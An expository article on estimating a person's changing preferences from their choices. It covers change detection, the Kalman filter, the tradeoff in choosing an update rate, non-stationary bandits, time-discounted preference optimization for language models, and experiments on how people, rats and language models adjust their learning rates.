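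The optimality results assume that the observations are independent and that the observer knows the probabilities of A and B both before and after the change. The first assumption fails if someone orders fish today because they had soup yesterday, and the second fails if the new utility is unknown. An observer with the same false alarm rate will then usually be slower than the optimal delay. But Lorden's measure is pessimistic about the delay, because a real flip can come just after a few stray Bs have raised the tally.

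### Rats with changing rewards

Animals can apparently come close to the ideal. Gallistel and colleagues (2001), in *The rat approximates an ideal detector of changes in rates of reward*, let rats choose between two levers that delivered rewarding brain stimulation at random intervals. Rats divide their time between such levers roughly in proportion to the rewards they get from each, so this division reveals their current estimate of the two reward rates. The rat is the estimator here, and it has to track the reward rates.

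In the main phase of the experiment, as Gallistel describes it in *Deconstructing the Law of Effect*, the two levers together offered 9.4 rewards a minute, split in one of five ratios from 9:1 to 1:9. The ratio changed without warning during each two-hour session. In more than 100 changes, the rats often went from one stable division of their time to another within five cycles of visiting both levers, and sometimes within a single cycle. An adaptive estimator with a small update rate would have passed gradually through the ratios in between.

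To judge the delay, the researchers gave the same sequence of rewards to a Bayesian detector that knew in advance that there would be one change. When a rat's behaviour shifted, the detector's probability that the rewards had changed was usually still low. Gallistel concludes that the rats responded as soon as there was appreciable evidence of a change, and that statistical analysis would not have let them respond sooner.

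The comparison measures only how soon the rats responded to real changes. A rat that shifts on weak evidence should also shift fairly often when nothing has changed, and the comparison doesn't count those false alarms. So it shows that the rats were fast, but not that they balanced speed and false alarms in the best way.

The rats also had much better evidence than the observer in the running example. If the ratio changes from 1:9 to 9:1 and these are the only two possibilities, each reward shifts the log-odds by 1.76 on average. Starting from 99 percent confidence in the old ratio, an ideal observer would reach even odds after about 3 rewards, or less than 20 seconds. For a change from 1:1 to 3:1, the same calculation gives about 35 rewards, or nearly 4 minutes.

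The rats adjusted to a change much more slowly after many sessions in which the ratio had stayed the same, and at the start of later sessions they temporarily went back to their old division of time. A rational estimator that learned h from experience would behave similarly, because a long stable period suggests that changes are rare. But Gallistel and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the logarithmic effect of h may be too small to account for the difference.

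Gallistel's model of the rats finds the point in the record where the reward rate most probably changed and calculates the odds that it changed at all. If these odds are high enough, the model discards the earlier data and estimates the new rate from the rewards since that point, rather than averaging over a fixed stretch of the past. The new estimate is based on very few rewards, so it can be inaccurate even when the detection is correct.

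### Gradual change and the Kalman filter

So far utility has stayed constant between sudden jumps. If it instead moves a little all the time, the rational estimator takes a different form. Suppose the quantity of interest takes a small random step before each observation, equally likely to be up or down, and each observation equals the current value plus random noise. Let q be the variance of the steps divided by the variance of the noise. If the steps and the noise both follow bell curves, the best estimator is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It moves its estimate by a fraction K of the latest error, and after an initial period K settles at

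K = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2

This is the adaptive rule with α = K. In 1960, a year before he proposed rational expectations, John Muth proved that if a series is a random walk plus noise, the best forecast is an average of past observations whose weights shrink by a constant factor with each step back in time. So the adaptive and the rational estimator can be the same. Eusepi and Preston note that the fraction in the old adaptive expectations rule is now derived as a Kalman rate.

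For small q, K is approximately the square root of q. If the variance of the steps is a hundred times smaller, the best update rate is about ten times smaller and the half-time about ten times longer. Suppose the chance of choosing A is near 0.5 and drifts with a typical step (one standard deviation) of 5 percentage points per choice. The variance of the steps is then 0.0025 and that of a single choice is 0.25, so q is 0.01 and K is 0.095. The update rate of 0.1 used above is therefore close to optimal for a person whose preferences drift this quickly. If the typical step is only half a percentage point, K drops to 0.01 and the half-time is 69 choices.

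These figures are approximate because a choice is either A or B rather than a measurement with bell-shaped noise, and a probability can't drift below 0 or above 1. Even with the best K, the estimated chance of A is typically off by 15 percentage points for the faster drift and 5 points for the slower one.

The filter is optimal only for the kind of change it assumes. K depends on q and not on the data, so a long run of surprising Bs doesn't make the filter faster. If the person's utility jumps, a Kalman filter with K = 0.01 takes 69 choices to close half the gap. An observer whose model includes jumps would suspect one much sooner. If utility moves steadily in one direction, the filter lags by a constant amount, as the adaptive estimator does, unless its model includes a trend.

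### A public learning about its central bank

In Erceg and Levin's disinflation model, a rational public updates by a constant fraction. The central bank's inflation target is the sum of two components, one whose changes are almost permanent and one that lasts a single quarter. People know how the bank sets interest rates, so they can work out the current target. But they can't see which part of it will last, so they use a Kalman filter to estimate the two components.

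Erceg and Levin fitted an update rate of 0.13 per quarter to the professional forecasts, which corresponds to a q of about 0.02. At this rate, people's estimates reflect 43 percent of a lasting drop in the target after a year, half after about 5 quarters, and 90 percent after more than 4 years.

These people apply a constant update rate to the target they infer from interest rates, whereas adaptive forecasters in the old sense apply it to past inflation. In late 1980, forecasters began to expect lower inflation before inflation had started to fall, which a rule based only on past inflation can't explain. An observer of a person's choices between A and B could likewise detect a change of utility sooner by using other evidence, if the change shows up there first.

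Real forecasters adjusted more slowly than the model. The model's forecast errors shrink by a constant fraction each quarter, but the actual errors showed little tendency to shrink even several years after the policy changed. In early 1984, forecasters still expected inflation of around 5 percent, nearly 2 percentage points higher than it turned out to be. People may have feared a sudden return to the old policy, a risk the model leaves out. Erceg and Levin suggest adding such a risk in future work.

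Both kinds of estimator can move by a constant fraction, so they are hard to tell apart from a single episode. *Adaptive expectations and reaction to information* (Liao, 2025) tests whether the update rate depends on the circumstances, as a rational one should. When inflation is more persistent, a Kalman filter gives new information more weight, so forecasters who use one should underreact less to news. Forecasters with a fixed update rate should underreact more. When different periods are compared, American forecasts fit the fixed rate better. But comparisons between different economic variables, which Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko published in 2015, favour the Kalman filter.

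## Choosing the update rate: speed against stability

After utility flips, an update rate of 0.3 closes half the gap in 2 choices, while a rate of 0.02 takes 35. But the faster rate makes the estimate react more strongly to every stray choice, even during the long stretches when utility stays the same. The best rate depends mainly on how often utility changes.

### Scatter when nothing changes

Suppose u stays at +1, so that the chance of choosing A stays at 0.731. Let σ² be the variance of a single choice, which is 0.731 × 0.269, or 0.197. The new estimate is (1 − α) times the old one plus α times the latest choice. The old estimate depends only on earlier choices, so the two parts are independent and their variances add:

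new variance = (1 − α)² × old variance + α²σ²

The variance stops changing when the two sides are equal, which happens at

variance of m = σ²α / (2 − α)

Lecture notes from Montana State University derive the same variance for control charts, which engineers use to notice when a production process has shifted. They also show that, from a known starting value, the variance reaches a fraction 1 − (1 − α)²ⁱ of its final level after i observations. With α = 0.1, it reaches 90 percent after 11 choices, so the scatter appears almost as quickly as the estimate adapts.

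The scatter in m matters most when m falls below 0.5, because the observer then believes that the person prefers B. The true chance of A is 0.231 above 0.5. If m roughly follows a bell curve, the share of time it spends below 0.5 is easy to calculate.

| Update rate α | Choices to close half the gap | Standard deviation of m | Time with the preference wrongly reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.19 | 11% |
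| 0.1 | 7 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 0.02 | 35 | 0.045 | almost never |

The bell curve slightly underestimates the chance of getting the sign wrong, because the true distribution has a longer tail towards 0.5. For α = 0.3, the exact chance is about 13 percent. Even when the sign is right, the estimated size of u can be well off. With α = 0.1, if m is one standard deviation too low or too high, the estimated u is 0.5 or 1.6 instead of 1.

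A constant update rate never gets rid of this scatter. Occasionally it can even carry the estimate a long way off. In QuantEcon's *Adaptive Learning and Escape Dynamics*, a government uses a constant rate to re-estimate how inflation affects unemployment, and its beliefs sometimes move far away from their usual equilibrium without any large shock. (The government's policy also affects the data it learns from, a complication that the running example leaves out for now.)

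Slow catch-up and false reversals can both be measured in lost utility. Suppose again that an assistant makes one pick for the person after each observed choice. With α = 0.1, the person loses about 7 units after every flip and about 1 more per 100 choices to false reversals. With α = 0.3, they lose only 2 units per flip but more than 10 per 100 choices. The higher rate is therefore better only if utility flips more often than about once in 50 choices. A rate of 0.02 is better than 0.1 only if flips are more than roughly 2,000 choices apart.

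### The best rate for a given pace of change

Squared error gives a simple formula for the best rate. Suppose the chance of A jumps by J every τ choices, and that the estimate has time to catch up before the next jump. The average gap starts at J and each choice multiplies it by 1 − α, so the squared gaps add up to J² / (α(2 − α)), or about J²/(2α) when α is small. Spreading this over τ choices and adding the variance gives

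mean squared error ≈ J²/(2ατ) + ασ²/2

The first term is the cost of lag and falls as α rises. The second is the cost of noise and rises with α. Their sum is smallest when they are equal:

best α = J / (σ√τ), with a mean squared error of Jσ/√τ

In the running example, J is 0.462 and σ is 0.443, so the best α is close to 1/√τ. If utility flips every 100 choices, the best α is about 0.10, and the estimated chance of A is typically off by 14 or 15 percentage points. If it flips every 1,000 choices, the best α is about 0.03 and the typical error is 8 points.

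The best half-time therefore grows with the square root of the time between changes, τ, so an observer using the best rate will take longest to notice a change in the people who change least often. The best half-time is 7 choices for τ = 100, 21 for τ = 1,000 and 67 for τ = 10,000.

The formula also agrees with the Kalman filter, whose best rate for slow drift is roughly √q, where q is the variance of the steps divided by the variance of the noise. A jump of J every τ choices contributes J²/τ of squared movement per choice, and using this as the variance of the steps gives exactly J/(σ√τ). So the best fixed rate is the same whether the squared movement comes in rare jumps or in many small random steps.

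A steady drift in one direction requires a different rate. If the chance of A moves by v per choice, the squared lag is v²/α², and the best α is the cube root of 4v²/σ². The best α is about 0.045 for the earlier drift from u = +1 to u = −1 over 200 choices, compared with 0.074 for a flip every 200 choices.

Sometimes no fixed update rate improves the estimate. For example, if u alternates between +0.2 and −0.2 every 100 choices, the chance of A is always 5 percentage points away from 0.5. Every positive update rate then gives a larger squared error than ignoring the data and assuming that the person is indifferent, because the noise adds more error than the information removes.

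### Misjudging the pace of change

An observer rarely knows J or τ. If the rate is c times the best one, one term of the error grows by a factor of c and the other shrinks by the same factor, so the total is multiplied by

(c + 1/c) / 2

The squared error is 1.25 times its minimum if the update rate is off by a factor of 2, and about 5 times its minimum if the rate is off by a factor of 10, whether the rate is too high or too low. Errors in τ matter less because the best rate depends on the square root of τ. An observer who thinks changes are four times rarer than they are will set the rate at half its best value, which makes the squared error 25 percent larger.

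The next table gives the typical error in the estimated chance of A, in percentage points, when u alternates between +1 and −1. An observer who always estimated 50 percent would be off by 23 points.

| Update rate α | Flip every 100 choices | Flip every 1,000 | Flip every 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19.7 | 18.7 | 18.6 |
| 0.1 | 14.7 | 10.7 | 10.2 |
| 0.02 | 20.8 | 8.6 | 5.0 |
| Best fixed rate | 14.7 | 8.1 | 4.5 |

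The factor-of-10 rule fails at the extremes. For τ = 100, a rate ten times the best one would exceed 1, which isn't allowed. A rate one tenth of the best multiplies the squared error by only about 2.5, because the estimate stays near 0.5, so it can't be off by much more than 23 points.

Update rates that are too high or too low by the same factor produce equal squared errors, but the errors follow different patterns. When the rate is too high, the estimate makes frequent, brief errors, both above and below the true utility. An estimate with too low a rate is accurate for long periods, but after the utility changes it stays too close to the old value for a long time.

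With τ = 1,000, even the best fixed rate, α = 0.033, is too low for the first 35 choices after each flip and too high for the remaining 965. Nearly half of the total squared error occurs in those first 35 choices.

### Regret in a changing environment

So far the observer has known the pace of change and used a simple estimator. Research on *bandit problems* shows how well any learner could do. In these problems, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's reward, like an assistant that orders someone's lunch and finds out whether they liked it. *Regret* is the total reward the learner loses compared with picking the best option at every moment, and it corresponds to the total loss defined earlier.

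When nothing changes, the regret of good algorithms grows only with the logarithm of T, the number of rounds. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) let the rewards jump at unknown times. One algorithm they analyse averages each option's past rewards with weights that shrink by a factor γ per round, adds a bonus for options with little recent data, and picks the option with the highest total. Here 1 − γ acts as the update rate.

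If the number of changes is known in advance, the recommended 1 − γ is proportional to √(changes/T). This is the 1/√τ rule again, since the average time between changes is T/changes. The regret is then at most on the order of √(changes × T) times a logarithm. If the number of changes stays fixed while T grows, the loss per round shrinks towards zero. If changes occur at a constant rate, the bound grows in proportion to T.

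They also prove that an algorithm with very low regret when nothing changes must have high regret when something does. Under mild conditions, multiplying an algorithm's regret when nothing changes by its regret when an inferior option becomes the best one for a while, at a random time, gives at least a constant times T. Ignoring constants, an algorithm with a regret of about 9 (the logarithm of 10,000) over 10,000 rounds without a change must have a regret of about 1,100 when there is one. An algorithm can have a regret of about 100 in both cases, but not much less in both.

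This happens because an algorithm that has strong evidence for one option being best stops trying the others, so it can't detect when one of them improves. The observer in the running example sees every choice the person makes, so it doesn't have this problem. For that observer, the tradeoff between performing well when utility is stable and performing well after it changes comes only from how much past data to use.

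Garivier and Moulines's simulation shows both causes of delay. Three options give a reward with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, and the third option's probability rises to 0.9 at round 3,000 and falls back at round 5,000. The standard algorithm, which gives all observations equal weight, reacts quickly to the rise because it has rarely tried the third option and its estimate is still uncertain. After the fall, it takes very long to return to the first option because it has collected many favourable observations of the third. The discounting algorithm recovers much sooner, although its 1 − γ is only 0.0025, which means an observation takes 277 rounds to lose half its weight.

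Counting changes is a poor measure when utility drifts, because every round then contains a small change. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit the total amount of movement instead. They add up the largest change in any option's expected reward from each round to the next and call the maximum allowed total V. With K options, the regret of the best possible algorithm in the worst case is of the order of

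(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

For 10,000 rounds, T^(2/3) is about 464, while √T is 100. The difference arises because, in the worst case, the best option changes many times and its advantage is too small for any algorithm to identify reliably before the next change. If V grows in proportion to T, so does the regret, and the learner's average performance never approaches the best possible.

Besbes and colleagues describe a tension between remembering and forgetting. Their algorithm deals with this by discarding everything it has learned at regular intervals. The best interval is proportional to (T/V)^(2/3). For two options, 5,000 rounds and V = 3, it is 157 rounds. In the cube-root rule for a steady drift, α is proportional to v^(2/3), which has the same exponent.

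In their simulations with a fixed V, regret grew roughly as T to the power of 0.70, close to the predicted 0.67. When V grew with the square root of T, the measured power was 0.92, compared with a predicted 0.83. They take the results as support for the theory, but regret grew noticeably faster than the formula predicts over the run lengths they tried (3,000 to 40,000 rounds).

An algorithm's method of forgetting old data seems to matter less than how much it forgets. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, show that periodic resets, a sliding window and a discount factor all achieve the best possible order of regret for a given V. *ParetoBandit* (2026) puts discounting to practical use in a system that sends each request to one of several language models, whose quality can change when a provider updates a model without notice.

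These results assume that the learner can observe rewards, but choices show only which option someone prefers. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) studies learners that see only noisy comparisons between pairs of options and don't know how many important shifts in preference will occur. In general, no algorithm can match the square-root rate without knowing that number. An algorithm can match it if two conditions hold whenever a person prefers A to B and B to C. The person must choose A over C at least as reliably as they choose A over B or B over C, and the margin for A over C must not exceed the other two margins combined. The logistic choice rule meets both conditions, so under that rule a learner can match the rate without knowing the number of shifts.

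### Down-weighting old preference data

Developers of language models face the same choice when they collect human judgements over months or years. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response they preferred. DPO assumes the logistic choice rule, with u as the difference in reward between the two responses. It gives every comparison the same weight, however old, as the plain average does with choices.

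Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, added a discount for age and called the result non-stationary DPO. If a comparison dates from time t and training takes place at time T, its contribution to the quantity that training minimises is

−γ^(T − t − 1) × ln(1 / (1 + exp(−û)))

Here û is the advantage that the model's probabilities imply for the preferred response. To calculate it, we compare how much more likely each response is under the model than under a fixed reference model. The logarithm is the ordinary DPO loss, which is large when the model favours the wrong response. The only addition is the factor in front, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in 13 or 14 time steps.

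Son and colleagues prove a bound for a simplified model whose reward is a weighted sum of d features. They measure regret as the reward lost at the present moment, rather than as a total over time. If the feature weights move by at most B in total and the dataset has n comparisons, regret is at most of the order of

d × √B × n^(−1/4)

apart from logarithms. For data without drift, comparable methods achieve n^(−1/2). Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. The discount that gives this result has 1 − γ = √(B/(dT)), another square-root rule, and it requires knowing B. The bound is also informative only if preferences move little overall. If B grows in proportion to the amount of data, the bound rises as more data come in.

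The experiments used Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023, and simulated the changes in preference. One set spread 10,000 comparisons over 100 time steps. One automatic reward model judged the comparisons before a change point and a second judged those after it. The test measured how often the trained model agreed with the second. Ordinary DPO did worse when the change came later or reversed more judgements, and it fell as much as 20 percentage points behind the other method. When the change was small or absent, the two methods performed equally well.

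The weights explain most of this. If the change comes at step 81, only 20 percent of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, so ordinary DPO mostly learns the old ones. With γ = 0.95, those comparisons carry 65 percent of the total weight, so they outweigh the old data but come far short of removing its influence. In the hardest cases, Son and colleagues report only that accuracy stayed above 50 percent.

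In another experiment, opinions on global issues shifted gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO predicted the final opinions with more than 60 percent accuracy, compared with about 55 percent for methods that ignore time. Adding the date to each prompt so that the model could learn the trend made no meaningful difference.

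The results are less useful for choosing γ. In a small synthetic test, accuracy stayed above 80 percent for every γ between 0.5 and 0.97, although 1 − γ varies by a factor of almost 17 over that range. The set-up partly explains this. Preferences had been constant for the last third of the record, which left 680 up-to-date comparisons, and accuracy depends only on the sign of each estimated preference, not on its size. In a third set of language-model experiments, which moved from judging responses by helpfulness to judging them by safety, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the change, which a developer with real data wouldn't know. Their formula gives 0.76 for a change at step 81 and 0.91 for one at step 51.

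### Work since 2024

Later methods apply the idea to other timescales and other parts of training. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) adds a time decay to DPO for multi-turn conversations, where a user may change their mind within minutes. It describes its method as the first to use such a decay in preference optimization, although Son and colleagues had already done so for datasets.

*ATLAS* (2026) changes the reference model instead of the weights on the data. DPO keeps a trained model close to its reference, which Son and colleagues leave fixed. If preferences drift far enough, a fixed reference pulls the model towards old behaviour, however recent the data are. *ATLAS* shows that, in a simplified setting with a finite number of actions, regularly replacing the reference can shrink the average loss per round towards zero, while a fixed reference can make the total loss grow at a constant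 rate. The proof doesn't cover the actual system, which replaces the reference only when a newer version passes a check.

A model can also forget too much, because some of what it learned earlier is still wanted. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual training, describes the goal as satisfying current preferences while preserving behaviour that earlier training has validated. Its general formula adds a penalty for moving away from earlier versions of the model. A large penalty, much like a low update rate, makes the model more stable but slower to follow a real change.

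A single discount is also too crude if some preferences last longer than others. *WASP* (2026), a method for adapting language models to individual users, measured how well different parts of a user's past writing help to predict their newest text. In both datasets, one of product reviews and one of abstracts, the most recent part helped most and the oldest least. The oldest part's advantage over another person's writing was about half the most recent part's advantage in one dataset, but only 7 percent of it in the other. These figures show that the useful life of old data varies widely, but they don't measure how fast preferences change, because writing also changes for other reasons, such as a new topic.

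*WASP* also includes a test with film ratings in which new ratings reverse a user's taste in some genres, confirm it in others and leave the rest unmentioned. A system has to revise its estimates for the reversed genres without losing those for the unmentioned ones. A discount based only on age can't do this, because it weakens the evidence about any genre the user hasn't rated lately. *PersonaMem-v3* points to the same difficulty in everyday requests. Many of the failures it describes come from reviving an interest that ended when a task was done, such as planning a cruise or shipping a car. It recommends that a system's memory record when a preference should stop applying, how recent it is and what evidence counts against it.

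*BECON* (Bui and Huynh, 2026) uses a variable weight instead of a fixed one. Its agent receives a statement of the current preferences, which may be out of date, and also infers them from recent events. The agent gives the inferred preferences more weight when it is confident about them and almost none when it is very unsure. In simulated control tasks with drifting preferences, this method outperformed existing ones.

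## Estimators that adjust their own update rate

Even the best fixed update rate is too low just after a change and too high the rest of the time. An estimator that adjusts its own rate can avoid this compromise by updating slowly while its predictions are accurate and quickly after a large prediction error. The benefit depends on how well it can distinguish a real change from noise.

### From a surprise to a higher rate

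The Pearce-Hall model of animal learning adds a measure of surprise to the adaptive rule. As *Sex difference in the weighting of expected uncertainty under chronic stress* sets it out, the model keeps a running average S of the size of recent errors and makes the update rate proportional to it:

S(t+1) = (1 − b) × S(t) + b × |y(t) − m(t)|

α(t+1) = k × S(t+1)

Here b sets how fast S follows the errors and k converts S into an update rate. After a change, the rule works as follows:

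1. The old estimate predicts badly, so the errors grow.
2. S rises towards the new error size.
3. The update rate rises with S, and the estimate moves faster.
4. As the estimate approaches the new value, the errors shrink, and S and the update rate fall back.

In the running example, this helps only a little. Even a perfect estimate of 0.731 is off by 0.269 after an A and by 0.731 after a B, so the average error is 0.393 when nothing has changed. Just after the flip, the average error is 0.607, only about 50% larger. With b = 0.3 and k chosen to give an update rate of 0.1 in calm periods, the estimate's average path crosses 0.5 after 6 choices instead of 7.

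A more elaborate rule calculates the probability that a change has just happened. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* gives its update rate as

α = Ω + (1 − Ω) × ρ

where Ω is the probability of a change since the last observation and ρ is the rate the observer would use if there had been none. Ω comes from Bayes' rule, which compares how probable the observation is with and without a change. Suppose the observer is predicting numbers between 0 and 300, expects a change 4 percent of the time and is normally off by about 10 (one standard deviation). An error of 30 then gives an Ω of 24 percent, and an error of 40 gives 91 percent. After a certain change the update rate is 1, and then 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which amounts to starting a new plain average.

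An observer can therefore sometimes detect a change from one number, but not from one choice. With h = 0.01, a single choice of B raises the probability of a change from 1 percent to 2.7 percent, even if the observer knows that u can only flip to −1.

### Telling change from noise

The error of 40 is convincing evidence of a change only because the numbers are usually predictable. If the standard deviation were 30 instead of 10, the same error would give an Ω of about 2 percent. An observer who doesn't know the noise level has to estimate it from the same data that might contain a change.

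Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, analyse this problem with the Kalman filter. They write its update rate as

α = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

where w is the variance of the observer's current belief, v is the variance of the real changes between observations and s is the variance of the noise. They call v volatility and s stochasticity. Both make observations harder to predict, but v raises the update rate and s lowers it. In their simulations, v is 0.5 or 1.5 and s is 1 or 3. With the lower values, the rate settles at 0.50. Tripling v raises it to 0.69, while tripling s lowers it to 0.33.

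The order of the observations shows whether the variation comes from real change or noise. If a record contains 50 As and 50 Bs, thoroughly mixed, the person is probably indifferent, and the observer should average over the whole record. If the 50 As come first, the person has almost certainly changed, and the observer should discard the first half. More generally, real change makes consecutive observations more alike, and noise makes them less alike. The observer can't tell which it is from a single surprising observation, and has to wait for the next ones.

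Piray and Daw's model estimates v and s together. It keeps many guesses about the pair, runs a Kalman filter for each, and gives more weight to the guesses that predict the observations better. Noise and change are alternative explanations for the same observations, so evidence for noise is also evidence against change.

They then disable each half of the model in turn. Without the part that estimates noise, the model treats extra noise as change, so its update rate rises when it should fall. An observer with this defect would react to every stray B from an erratic person. Without the part that estimates volatility, the model treats real change as noise, so its update rate falls when it should rise. An observer with this defect would hold on to the old estimate most firmly when the person changes most.

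Older animal experiments fit this account. In one by Hall and Pearce, rats learned that a tone predicted a shock. If the shock failed to come a few times after a long stable period, the rats learned faster about a stronger shock. But if food has followed a cue only half the time from the start, animals keep responding to the cue for longer after the food stops than if food had always followed it. The joint model reproduces both results because it infers change in the first case and noise in the second. A model that estimates only volatility gets the second result wrong.

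Piray and Daw also suggest that people with anxiety underestimate noise and so mistake it for change. They cite a study of 122 people in which the anxious participants were more likely to switch options after a loss. But an experiment by Browning and colleagues found no significant overall effect of anxiety on the update rate. Rats with damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in learning from reward and threat, do show a reversed response. After an unexpected change in what a light predicted, they learned more slowly, while healthy rats learned faster.

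An observer who recognises an unusual event may still be right to ignore it. In *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, participants placed a shield to block cannonballs. In one condition the cannon's aim drifted slowly, and an occasional ball landed at a random place on the circle. Such a ball is very surprising but doesn't help predict where the next one will land, so the best response is to leave the shield where it is. Similarly, an observer estimating someone's utility would do best to leave the estimate unchanged after a single out-of-character choice made as a favour to a friend.

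### How people adjust their update rates

Several experiments have tested whether people adjust their update rates correctly. The participants tracked a reward or a number instead of another person's utility.

Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, asked 18 people to choose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle. In the stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75 percent of the time. In the volatile phase of 170 trials, the chance that blue was correct switched between 80 and 20 percent every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants did the volatile phase first. The researchers fitted one update rate to each person's choices in each phase and found higher rates in the volatile phase (t(17) = 2.91, p < 0.005). On average, the rates were close to those of a Bayesian learner that estimated the volatility from the outcomes.

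That learner was not especially fast. After 120 stable trials, the chance of blue fell from 75 to 20 percent, and 15 trials later the learner still gave substantial probability to both no change and a large one. By then, an observer who knew that 75 and 20 percent were the only possible values would have gained about 10 units of log-odds on average, enough to overturn odds of 20,000 to one. The learner had not been given the new value, and its estimate of how often changes occur was low after the stable phase. Its uncertainty subsided after another 25 trials, and from then on its estimate of how often changes occur was higher.

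The difference in update rate between stable and volatile phases may depend on the method of analysis. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* used models that calculate a separate update rate for each trial and found no significant difference (p = 0.92). It suggests that the unequal lengths of the phases in the original design may explain why the results differ.

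Rates inferred from choices are indirect, so other researchers have measured update rates directly. *A Computational Role for Arousal in Optimal Inference* (Nassar, 2012) reprints an experiment that Nassar and colleagues published in 2010, in which people predicted the next number in a series. The numbers varied around a mean that jumped without warning, on average once every 25 trials. Their standard deviation was constant within each block of 200 trials and ranged from 5 to 35 across blocks. After each number, participants moved their prediction part of the way towards it, and the fraction they moved was their update rate for that trial.

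Participants' update rates rose after errors that were large relative to the current noise, so the same error raised the rate more in less noisy blocks. After a jump, the errors shrank quickly but the rates fell only gradually. Participants who also stated a range for the next number gave the widest ranges just after a jump, which suggests their uncertainty kept the rates high.

People varied widely around these averages. The correlation between relative error size and update rate was only 0.15, and the average rate per person ranged from 0.07 to 0.71. A fixed rate of 0.07 would close half of a gap in 10 observations, and a fixed rate of 0.71 would do so in one. Nassar and colleagues could explain much of this variation by assuming that people differed in how often they expected the mean to jump. Most people behaved as if they expected jumps much more often than the true frequency of 4 percent.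 *Demystifying excessively volatile human learning* likewise reports that people tend to assume abrupt changes even in a stable environment.

*Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* (Foucault and Meyniel, 2024) reports the experiment most relevant to the running example. In it, 96 people did two tasks, each of which involved estimating a hidden quantity that jumped at random times. They saw a new observation every 1.5 seconds and reported their current estimate with a slider. In one task, they estimated the position of a hidden person from where the person's snowballs landed. In the other, they estimated the chance of blue from a series of blue and yellow circles, which is the same problem as estimating the chance of A from a series of As and Bs.

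After a jump in position, people's update rate rose to nearly 1 at the first snowball, meaning they in effect discarded their old estimate, and it soon fell. After a jump in probability, the rate rose more smoothly and was still elevated at the eighth circle. In both tasks, the average pattern nearly matched that of the optimal Bayesian estimator (a correlation of 0.99).

Foucault and Meyniel attribute the difference to how much one observation reveals. One distant snowball is strong evidence of a jump, so the update rate depends mainly on the probability of a change. One yellow circle is only weak evidence, so the rate depends mainly on how uncertain the person already was. The gradual response to probabilities is therefore close to optimal.

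### Language models in changing tasks

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) tested people and language models on a similar task, in which the correct responses to several stimuli reversed together. In some sessions, both people and models reversed all their responses after a single error. In the other sessions, both relearned the responses gradually. A single error can justify a complete reversal only if errors rarely happen by chance and the learner already knows the alternative. Neither condition is met when the learner is estimating the utility of someone who picks the less preferred option 27 percent of the time.

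An estimator that learns quickly at first may still be slow to adjust after a change. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that language models identified the best-paying card decks in a gambling task faster than people did, but this doesn't show how quickly they would respond if the best decks changed.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to imitate participants in psychology experiments. Centaur chose repeatedly between two options whose rewards were reversed once during the task. Over 32 runs, it shifted away from the formerly better option weakly and to varying degrees, and in some runs it didn't shift at all. Centaur's training data included a similar task with several reversals, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result.

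*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) points to a possible cause of such failures. At their least random settings, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model chose the better of two options 95 to 98 percent of the time and rarely rechecked the other. Rarely rechecking works well while the rewards stay the same but delays the response to a change, as it does for bandit algorithms. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable than these three and may behave differently.

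### PEARL: forgetting only what has failed

Raising an estimator's update rate for everything and discounting only by age both discard what was still correct. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes a method that forgets selectively. The system chooses which of several language-model responses to show a user and receives the user's rating of that response only.

A small neural network predicts each rating. Its last layer describes a combination of user and response by a list g of 128 numbers, its features. The system also tracks how much data it has about different combinations of features. It starts with a multiple of the identity matrix and adds the product ggᵀ after every interaction, which gives a matrix A. Its uncertainty about a response is √(gᵀA⁻¹g), which is small if it has seen many similar cases. In an ordinary neural bandit this uncertainty only shrinks, so the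 system stops experimenting with the features it knows best, even after the user's preferences about them have changed. PEARL changes this in the third step below:

1. For each candidate response, add a bonus to the predicted rating. The bonus is 4 × ε × the uncertainty, where ε is a running average of the size of recent errors for this user. Show the response with the highest total.
2. Observe the rating and reduce the uncertainty along the features of that response.
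3. If the error was larger than ε, restore some uncertainty along the same features, in proportion to the squared error but never beyond the starting level. (PEARL skips this step when ε is 0.05 or less.)
4. Move ε 70 percent of the way towards the size of the latest error.
5. After every 1,000 interactions, retrain the network on up to 2,000 of the most recent ratings and recompute A.

A surprise therefore makes PEARL experiment more, but it doesn't increase the weight of new ratings in the network's training. The extra experimenting wouldn't help the observer in the running example, who sees every choice anyway.

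Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. They kept 5,011 interactions, each with four candidate responses whose ratings clearly differed. After initial training, they inverted all the ratings of some users, so that each user's favourite response became their least favourite. The table gives the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data.

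| Method | No users flipped | 25% flipped | 50% flipped | 75% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.681 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.667 |
| PEARL without step 3 | not reported | 0.649 | 0.616 | 0.640 |
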